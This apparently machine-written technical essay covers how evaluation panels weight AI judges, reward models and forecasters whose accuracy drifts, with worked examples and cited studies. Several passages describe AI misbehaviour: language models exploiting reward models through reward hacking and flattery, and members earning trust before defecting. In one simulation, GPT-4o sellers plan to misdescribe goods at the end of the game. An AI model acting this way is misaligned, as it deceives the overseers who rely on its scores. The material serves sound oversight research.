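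Agreement with the verdict is a better guide to a judge's accuracy when no single judge controls the verdict. Suppose the panel scores its members against an unweighted majority vote. A's agreement with the verdict then drops from 91% to 74% after its accuracy falls, while B's stays at 81%. The panel now marks down the right judge, but it gives up the extra accuracy it got from following A while A was good.

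Another option is to leave the member being scored out of the consensus. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) does this when measuring how far each AI judge's scores are from the consensus. With five judges, including the judge's own score would make every deviation 20% smaller. In the three-judge panel, when B and C agree, A agrees with them in 86% of cases, and this falls to 58% after A gets worse.

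Panels that debate should score the answers members gave before the discussion. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) looked at groups of three language models that began split two to one and ended unanimous. The final answer matched the initial majority on 73% to 83% of questions. The third vote in such a group is often a copy of the other two, so it isn't new evidence that they were right.

### Finding the bad judge without labels

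If the judges' errors are independent, we can work out each judge's accuracy from how often each pair agrees. B and C agree on 62.5% of cases both before and after A's accuracy fell. If B had really got worse, it would have agreed less often with C too.

To turn this into an estimate, let r be twice the agreement rate between two judges, minus one. If p is a judge's accuracy, then r for A and B is (2p_A − 1)(2p_B − 1), and likewise for the other pairs. This gives

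(2p_A − 1)² = r_AB × r_AC / r_BC.

After A's fall, the right side is 0.10 × 0.10/0.25 = 0.04. Assuming A is better than chance, 2p_A − 1 is 0.2, so A's accuracy is 60%. The same calculation for B gives 75%.

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method does this more generally, estimating the right answers and each member's error rates together. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) compared it with a simpler rule that adjusts people's weights by how much they agree with the weighted verdict. In simulations, Dawid and Skene's method did much better than the simpler rule, which barely improved on a majority vote. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) also found clear gains over a majority vote in simulations with unequal, independent judges.

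These methods can still use stale evidence. Xu and colleagues' ranking method uses only the judges' comparisons to estimate how sensitive each judge is to differences in quality, but it assumes that this sensitivity stays fixed. If a panel's judges change, its operator would have to refit such a model on recent cases.

Shared mistakes are a bigger problem. If B and C are each right 75% of the time but always make the same errors, r for that pair is 1, and the formula estimates that both are 100% accurate. Even if A is right 95% of the time, the formula still puts B and C at 100% and A at only 72.5%.

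Comparing forecasts can sometimes reveal more than whether the forecasters agree. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, give an example with two calibrated forecasters, meaning that rain falls on a third of the days when they say one third. Over three equal periods, one forecaster says 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, and the other says 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The only chances of rain consistent with both are 2/3, 0 and 2/3, so the middle period must have been dry, though neither forecaster said so. This inference works only if the panel knows that both are still calibrated, and that knowledge can also go stale.

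### How many labels break the loop

*Crowd & Prejudice* (2012) proves that methods based on agreement alone can't rule out everyone reporting a shared prejudice instead of the truth. A few trusted labels are generally enough to prevent this.

The number of labels needed depends on which cases the panel checks. If it checks cases at random, it needs 14 labels to tell whether A is right 95% or 60% of the time. Nine are enough if it checks only cases where A overrules both B and C, because A is right in 68% of those before its accuracy falls and 14% afterward. If A is right in fewer than four of the nine, the panel should stop following it.

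The table compares several ways of checking. The last column shows how many fewer correct verdicts the panel reaches than a majority vote would, from A's fall to the end of the test.

| Cases checked | Labels per 1,000 cases while A is accurate | Cases needed to detect A's fall | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 14 | 3 |
| Random 5% | 50 | 280 | 53 |
| Random 2% | 20 | 700 | 131 |
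| All where A overrules B and C | 88 | 34 | 6 |
| A fifth of those where A overrules B and C | 18 | 171 | 32 |

Labelling fewer than 2% of cases can therefore limit the loss to about 32 verdicts, roughly the same as labelling every case without applying time decay.

The panel must keep these labels separate from the agreement scores. If it checks a random 5% of cases, scores the rest by agreement with its own verdicts, and combines the two, A's recorded accuracy after the fall will be 98%, because 95% of A's record is still automatically marked correct.

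Checking only the cases where judges disagree also misses errors they all make. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses one such error, where several AI judges overlook the same false statement. It estimates when their agreement is risky and sends those approvals to be checked against sources.

Random human checks protect against any type of error that AI judges share. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a method that combines AI judgments with randomised human checks of 5% to 15% of cases. One simulation made the judges fail together by reversing an influence common to all of them on about 8% of cases. The method's error guarantees still held, because they depend on the random checks and not on the judges' accuracy. More accurate judges only reduce the number of human labels the method needs.

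## When members or the models they judge adapt to the weights

Weighting a panel's members by their past records can help make those records stale. If a company trusts a reward model, it trains its language model to score well on it, and this training steers the language model toward answers that the reward model overrates. A member may also behave well until its good record has earned it enough influence, and then stop.

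### How reliance makes a reward model's record expire

Developers usually fit a reward model to people's choices between answers that the language model wrote before training. As training changes the language model, its answers stop resembling the ones used to fit the reward model and measure its accuracy.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why more data of the original kind doesn't solve this. A reward model is usually too simple to match human preferences everywhere, so a better fit on some answers means a worse fit on others. Unlimited comparisons of the original answers would give developers the best possible reward model for those answers, but generally not for the answers the language model writes later.

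Training also favours answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose a language model writes eight equally good answers, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and follow a bell curve around zero. The errors cancel out on average across all eight answers, but the reward model still overrates the top-scoring answer, which training will reinforce, by an average of 1.42 standard deviations.

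If a panel combines several reward models, this effect is largest for the one with the most weight. Suppose three reward models have independent errors of the same size and weights of 60%, 20% and 20%. The first overrates the top-scoring answer by 1.29 standard deviations on average, and the other two by 0.43 each, because a model's expected error on the chosen answer is proportional to its weight. With equal weights, all three would overrate it by 0.82. So a reward model given a large weight for its past accuracy also tends to lose that accuracy fastest.

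Ackermann and colleagues' remedy is to keep the old comparisons but change how much each one counts. A comparison gets the weight

(current probability of both answers)/(original probability of both answers),

where each probability is the chance that the language model writes those two answers to the prompt. If the current model is three times as likely as the original to write the preferred answer, and half as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison counts 1.5 times. The researchers refitted the reward model with these weights at intervals during training, without any new labels. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, Ackermann and colleagues got better final models this way than with standard training.

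This method weights old evidence by its relevance instead of its age. However, the fit can be noisy because a few comparisons with very large weights can dominate it. Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 reduces the noise but leaves part of the shift uncorrected.

### Four rounds of retraining

Many developers instead collect new comparisons from the current language model and train a new reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested several ways of doing this over four rounds. In each round, a 410-million-parameter language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters and picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and trained the language model against it. The large reward model's scores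 also served as the measure of true quality.

The test covered three ways of using the comparisons from earlier rounds. The language model restarted from its original version in every round.

| Comparisons used | Number in round four | True quality after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Much better than after one round |
| Equal samples from all rounds | 1,000 | Slightly better than latest only |
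| All rounds pooled | 4,000 | Best |

Wolf and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far training had moved the language model from its original version. After one round of training, true quality collapsed once the divergence passed about 200, and the average score became negative. After four rounds, the score stayed positive at that divergence with all three methods. Pooling had the clearest advantage at divergences between 50 and 200 and was already ahead in round two.

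Pooling also had four times as much data by round four, so its win doesn't show that an old comparison is as useful as a new one. The sampled version tests this more fairly because it used as many comparisons as the latest-round version. About three quarters of its comparisons were old by round four, and it still did slightly better than the latest-round version. The old comparisons therefore did no harm, and pooling's advantage over the other two probably came mostly from having more data.

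The gains became small after the third round. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with every method, meaning that scores had risen more than true quality.

They also tried keeping the old reward models. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far did no better than using the latest alone. Averaging their parameters into a single model gave similar results. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, using either the average or the lowest score worked much better, and came close to pooling by round four. None of these methods weighted the reward models by measured accuracy, so the experiment doesn't test whether such weights would have helped.

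The harm from a bad reward model can also continue after the reward model is replaced. In another test, Wolf and colleagues kept training the same language model from round to round instead of restarting it. The language model exploited its reward model again in round two, and its average true score never rose above zero in rounds three and four, even with newer reward models. A company that corrects a panel's weights may therefore also have to go back to an earlier version of the language model that the panel helped train.

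### Old labels last longer than old accuracy scores

Human labels on pairs of answers stay correct as long as the standard of correctness doesn't change, but an accuracy score based on them can still go out of date, because it is an average over a particular mix of answers and that mix can change.

Suppose people have labelled 1,000 pairs of answers, 800 of them plain and 200 flattering. A reward model picks the better answer in 90% of the plain pairs and 60% of the flattering ones, so its overall accuracy is 84% and its log-odds weight is 1.66. Training then makes the language model more flattering, raising the share of flattering pairs to 70% in its new output. The reward model's accuracy falls to 69%, so its weight should fall to 0.80.

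The old labels are enough to work this out. If each flattering pair counts 3.5 times and each plain pair 0.375 times, the old record also gives 69%. The panel can use the same labels to test a new reward model, as long as the developers didn't train the model on them. But if the language model starts writing a kind of answer that the old pairs don't include, the panel needs new labels.

But new labels don't always help if the language model being trained produces the answers that people label. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that the next reward model then learns from the language model's own answers. If most of those answers exploit an error in the current reward model, retraining can reinforce the error. In a small simulation where the researchers knew the true quality of every output, standard repeated training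 first moved the model toward the best output and then away from it.

The language model was most likely to exploit the reward model when the reward model was too small to represent true quality. Larger reward models did much better, which is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' finding that they improved results. Pooling may also protect against exploitation, because it retains comparisons made before the language model learned to exploit the reward model. In Gauthier and colleagues' simulation, the reward model learned from only the latest 50 outputs.

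Gauthier and colleagues' remedy reduces the reward for answers that the reward model seems to overrate. It finds these answers without extra labels by comparing the reward model before and after its latest retraining. If retraining lowered an answer's score, the earlier version had probably overrated it. They tested this on a language model with 1 billion parameters, using 817 questions and another language model as the judge. The judge preferred the corrected model's answer on 242 questions and the standard model's on 201, with 374 ties. A version that could consult the simulated human preferences did much better, winning 440 to 256, so comparing the old and new reward models captured only part of the possible gain.

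### Credit for being easy to learn from

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the influence of four reward models during training. For each batch of prompts, a bandit algorithm chose one reward model to rank the answers, balancing the use of models that had done well against trying the others. The language model then trained on the rankings, and the reward model got more credit when the language model's training loss was lower. A low loss meant that the language model had learned to separate the preferred answers clearly from the rejected ones.

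The table gives the average accuracy of Llama-3-8B on three reasoning benchmarks after training with different methods.

| How the reward models were used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LASeR | 76.3% |
| All, using only the pairs of answers on which they agreed most | 75.4% |
| The one with the best leaderboard score | 74.9% |
| One at random for each batch | 74.7% |
| All, with weights updated much as in Hedge | 74.1% |
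| All, with equal weights | 73.7% |

Using one randomly chosen reward model at a time worked better than averaging all four models' scores, with equal or learned weights, but worse than training only on the answer pairs they agreed on most. So about 1.1 points of LASeR's 2.7-point lead over equal weights could come from using one reward model at a time, and the other 1.6 from choosing that model well.

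LASeR's credit doesn't measure whether a reward model's rankings are right. A model that always preferred the longer answer would produce easily learned rankings, so it could earn a lot of credit. The algorithm's running totals had no forgetting factor, although the language model changed with every batch. Nguyen and colleagues mention unstable feedback from reward models only as a difficulty for future methods based on reinforcement learning.

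### Earning credit and then spending it

Human members can adapt to their weights too. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 finding by Cabral and Hortaçsu that eBay sellers got 44% more negative feedback before leaving the site. A seller who is about to leave has little reason to protect a good record.

Lei and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a simulated market where GPT-4o, an older language model, played all the buyers and sellers. Sellers knew the true quality of their goods, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and running totals of each seller's good and bad ratings. When the researchers asked the sellers about their plans, every one showed an intention to exploit the end of the game, when bad ratings could no longer hurt them.

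No single memory length handles this well. Suppose judge A in the three-judge example is right 60% of the time for 200 cases and then returns to 95%. With its full record of 1,000 old cases, A controls the panel's verdicts for about 167 of the 200 bad cases. With 10,000 old cases, it would control all 200. With a forgetting factor of 0.98, A loses control after about 8 bad cases but regains it after about 95 good ones. By then the record contains almost nothing from before the bad spell, so A would regain control just as quickly if it had already had several bad spells.

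A deposit can discourage bad behaviour without relying on memory. In another version of Lei and colleagues' market, sellers could back a claim about quality with a deposit, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. The deposit on goods advertised as high quality was $8, more than the $6 profit from passing off low-quality goods as high quality. Sales of misdescribed goods fell from about 46 to 14 per run, and the buyers' total benefit nearly doubled.

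Those averages come from only five runs of each market, and the results depended on the setting. When sellers could talk to one another and were under financial pressure, the markets without deposits had only 7 to 10 misdescribed sales per run. During a simulated price war, deposits reduced the number from 9.8 to 8.0, a difference well within the variation between runs. A panel could ask its members for deposits only if someone could later check whether their outputs were right.

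### Slow to gain, fast to lose

A panel can also let credit fall faster than it rises. The forgetting rule in the Beta reputation system treats successes and failures alike. MiniRep, the system for combining debating models that Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, uses two rates. A member's recent quality score moves 30% of the way toward a result below it, but only 8% of the way toward a result above it.

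If a member with a score of 0.90 gives an answer worth 0.40, its score falls to 0.75. It then needs nine answers in a row worth 0.90 to recover half the loss, and 14 to get back above 0.85.

This makes it expensive to spend credit, but it also penalises ordinary mistakes. If a panel applied the same two rates to yes-or-no verdicts, a judge that is right with probability p would have an average score of

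0.08p/(0.08p + 0.30(1 − p)).

| True accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|
| 95% | 84% |
| 75% | 44% |
| 60% | 29% |

The scores rank the judges correctly, but they are far too low to use as accuracies. A judge who is right 75% of the time scores 44%, which the log-odds rule would turn into a weight of −0.22, so the judge's vote would count for the opposite side. Adding ln(0.30/0.08) = 1.32 to the log-odds corrects the average score for judges at every level of accuracy.

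MiniRep doesn't use log-odds weights, and its long-term average treats good and bad results alike. But its recent score still favours consistency, so if two members have the same average quality, the more erratic one gets less credit. That makes sense if erratic behaviour may be a sign of manipulation, but it is unfair to an honest member whose cases vary more in difficulty.

### Checking the current answer as well as the record

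However quickly credit falls, a panel that relies only on records can't react to a bad answer until it has already counted it. MiniRep therefore checks each answer first. It estimates the answer's quality from its agreement with the other answers and from a small language model trained to recognise correct ones. It then multiplies the member's historical weight by

exp(3 × (quality − median quality)).

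An answer that is 0.2 above the median gets 82% more weight, and one that is 0.2 below gets 45% less. A separate detector checks for signs of manipulation. If MiniRep flags an answer, it cuts the answer's weight to almost nothing, however good the member's record is, and restricts the member for the next few tasks. The member's record of suspicious behaviour clears faster after several good answers in a row, but doesn't clear at all if the member gives no usable answers.

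MiniRep also limits the influence of copies. If three members run on the same language model and have equal weights, their combined weight is at most 1.11 times the weight of one.

Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep with groups of ten members, up to three of which could attack. For each of three benchmarks, they used 100 tasks and 112 combinations of attack, attackers and group. The members didn't debate, so the results compare only ways of combining their first answers. The table shows the average scores of MiniRep and of the best of seven alternatives, which included a majority vote and the Beta system.

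| Task | Best alternative, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best alternative, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH) | 59.3% | 66.8% | 54.4% | 62.0% |
| Emotion labels, exact match (GoEmotions) | 21.5% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 21.2% |
| Emotion labels, with partial credit | 36.4% | 34.4% | 34.9% | 33.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval Pro) | 79.5% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 78.2% |

The clearest improvement was in maths, where MiniRep beat every alternative in 84 of the 112 attacked conditions. Elsewhere the results were mixed. MiniRep did worse than the best alternative on programming when there was no attack, and on emotion labels with partial credit with or without an attack.

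Its lead in maths was about 7.5 points with or without attackers. This suggests the gain came mainly from recognising wrong answers of any kind, and much less from handling stale credit better. The alternatives that kept records also received the small model's quality estimates, but only after the panel had decided, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the check from that of the members' histories.

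A more direct test of spent credit used attackers that behaved well for the first 30 tasks. On programming, MiniRep beat the best alternative in five of eight such conditions, tied in two and lost in one. It won by only one to three tasks out of 100. MiniRep updates its records from its own quality estimates rather than known right answers, so it shares some weaknesses of credit based on agreement.

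### Does weighting by record reward honesty?

Members can respond to the weights without being malicious. A language model that grades answers has no stake in its own weight, but the company that runs it may have one, especially if payment depends on weight. A forecaster who wants influence may have a reason to report a probability other than the one they believe.

Weighting forecasters by their Brier scores may encourage them to exaggerate, even though the Brier score itself rewards honest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster has a small share of the weight in a large panel that uses Hedge with a learning rate of 0.5, and everyone else forecasts 0.50. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.70, reporting 0.70 gives the best expected Brier score, but reporting 0.75 gives the highest expected weight. With a learning rate of 1, the report that maximizes expected weight rises to 0.81. Bolder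 forecasts are favored because weight grows exponentially as losses fall, so a decrease in loss adds more weight than an equal increase removes.

Hao and Duan use a rule that multiplies each weight by 1 − a × (squared error). This rule removes the incentive in this example because the expected weight depends only on the expected squared error, which an honest forecast minimises. But in general, a forecaster's share of the weight also depends on how the other forecasters do, and the forecaster may care about many future questions.

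Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, give the first rule that makes honesty the best policy for forecasters who care about being chosen on any future question, while the panel's regret per question still shrinks toward zero. Before each new question, the rule works as follows:

1. For every past question, pick one member at random.
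2. Give that member a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4, where the loss is between 0 and 1.
3. Follow the member with the fewest penalty points, breaking ties at random.

An honest forecast gives a member the lowest chance of a penalty point and doesn't affect anyone else's chance. The proof assumes that members treat the questions as unrelated, so it might not hold for two questions about the same election, for example.

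This guarantee comes with a larger bound on regret, because each past question provides evidence about only one member. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the bound grows with √(TN) for T questions and N members, compared with √(T ln N) when the panel can assume its members are honest. With 100 members, that makes it nearly five times as large.

The three-judge panel shows how much this can reduce accuracy. If the panel treats verdicts as forecasts of 0 or 1, A receives about 171 penalty points on average over its first 1,000 cases, and B and C receive about 188 each. Differences due to chance are as large as that gap, so the panel follows A only about 70% of the time. As a result, it is right on about 89% of cases, compared with 95% if it always followed A.

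Honest reporting also doesn't prevent stale credit. After A's accuracy falls to 60%, A still has fewer expected penalty points than B for about 1,333 cases, the same delay as with Hedge. The regret guarantee in Komiyama and colleagues' paper doesn't rule out this delay because it compares the panel with the best single member over the whole run. Running the lotteries over a window of recent questions should shorten the delay and keep honest reporting the best strategy, since each choice would still be a contest over a fixed set of questions. But the existing regret proof wouldn't cover this version.

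### Wagers in place of track records

Instead of calculating weights from past accuracy, a panel can ask its members to bet on their own forecasts. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, design such a scheme for language models. Each model submits a prediction and a wager, and the wagers serve as the weights. Once the outcome is known, a model that wagered w receives

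w × (its score − baseline − c × w),

where the baseline depends only on the other models' predictions and wagers, and c is a constant that makes large wagers expensive. A negative result means that the model pays.

A model can't change the baseline, so for any wager, it earns the most on average by predicting honestly. That remains true even if it would revise its prediction after seeing the others. The best wager is the model's estimate of its expected advantage over the baseline, divided by 2c. If c is 0.25, an estimate of 0.05 gives a wager of 0.10, and an estimate of 0.10 gives a wager of 0.20. If the estimate is negative, the model should wager nothing.

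In an older scheme, a model's payout is its wager times the difference between its score and the weighted average of all the scores. A model does best by wagering either nothing or the maximum, so wagers give a panel very little information for setting weights. The new scheme fixes this, but its operator may run a loss, up to a limit set in advance. On several question-answering benchmarks and one forecasting benchmark, the new scheme's combined predictions were about as accurate as those from methods that learn the weights centrally.

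The weights in this scheme can change with every question, so a model that can detect its weakness on legal questions can abstain from them, regardless of its record. But the models have to use their payouts on earlier questions to learn how much to wager, and what they learned can go out of date when other models improve.

Past accuracy can also re-enter the weights through members' winnings. Luo and colleagues show that under a variant of the older scheme, honest forecasters who reinvest their winnings have weights that follow the same kind of multiplicative updates as Hedge. A member that became rich while it was accurate would keep its influence after it got worse, until it had lost enough money to the others.
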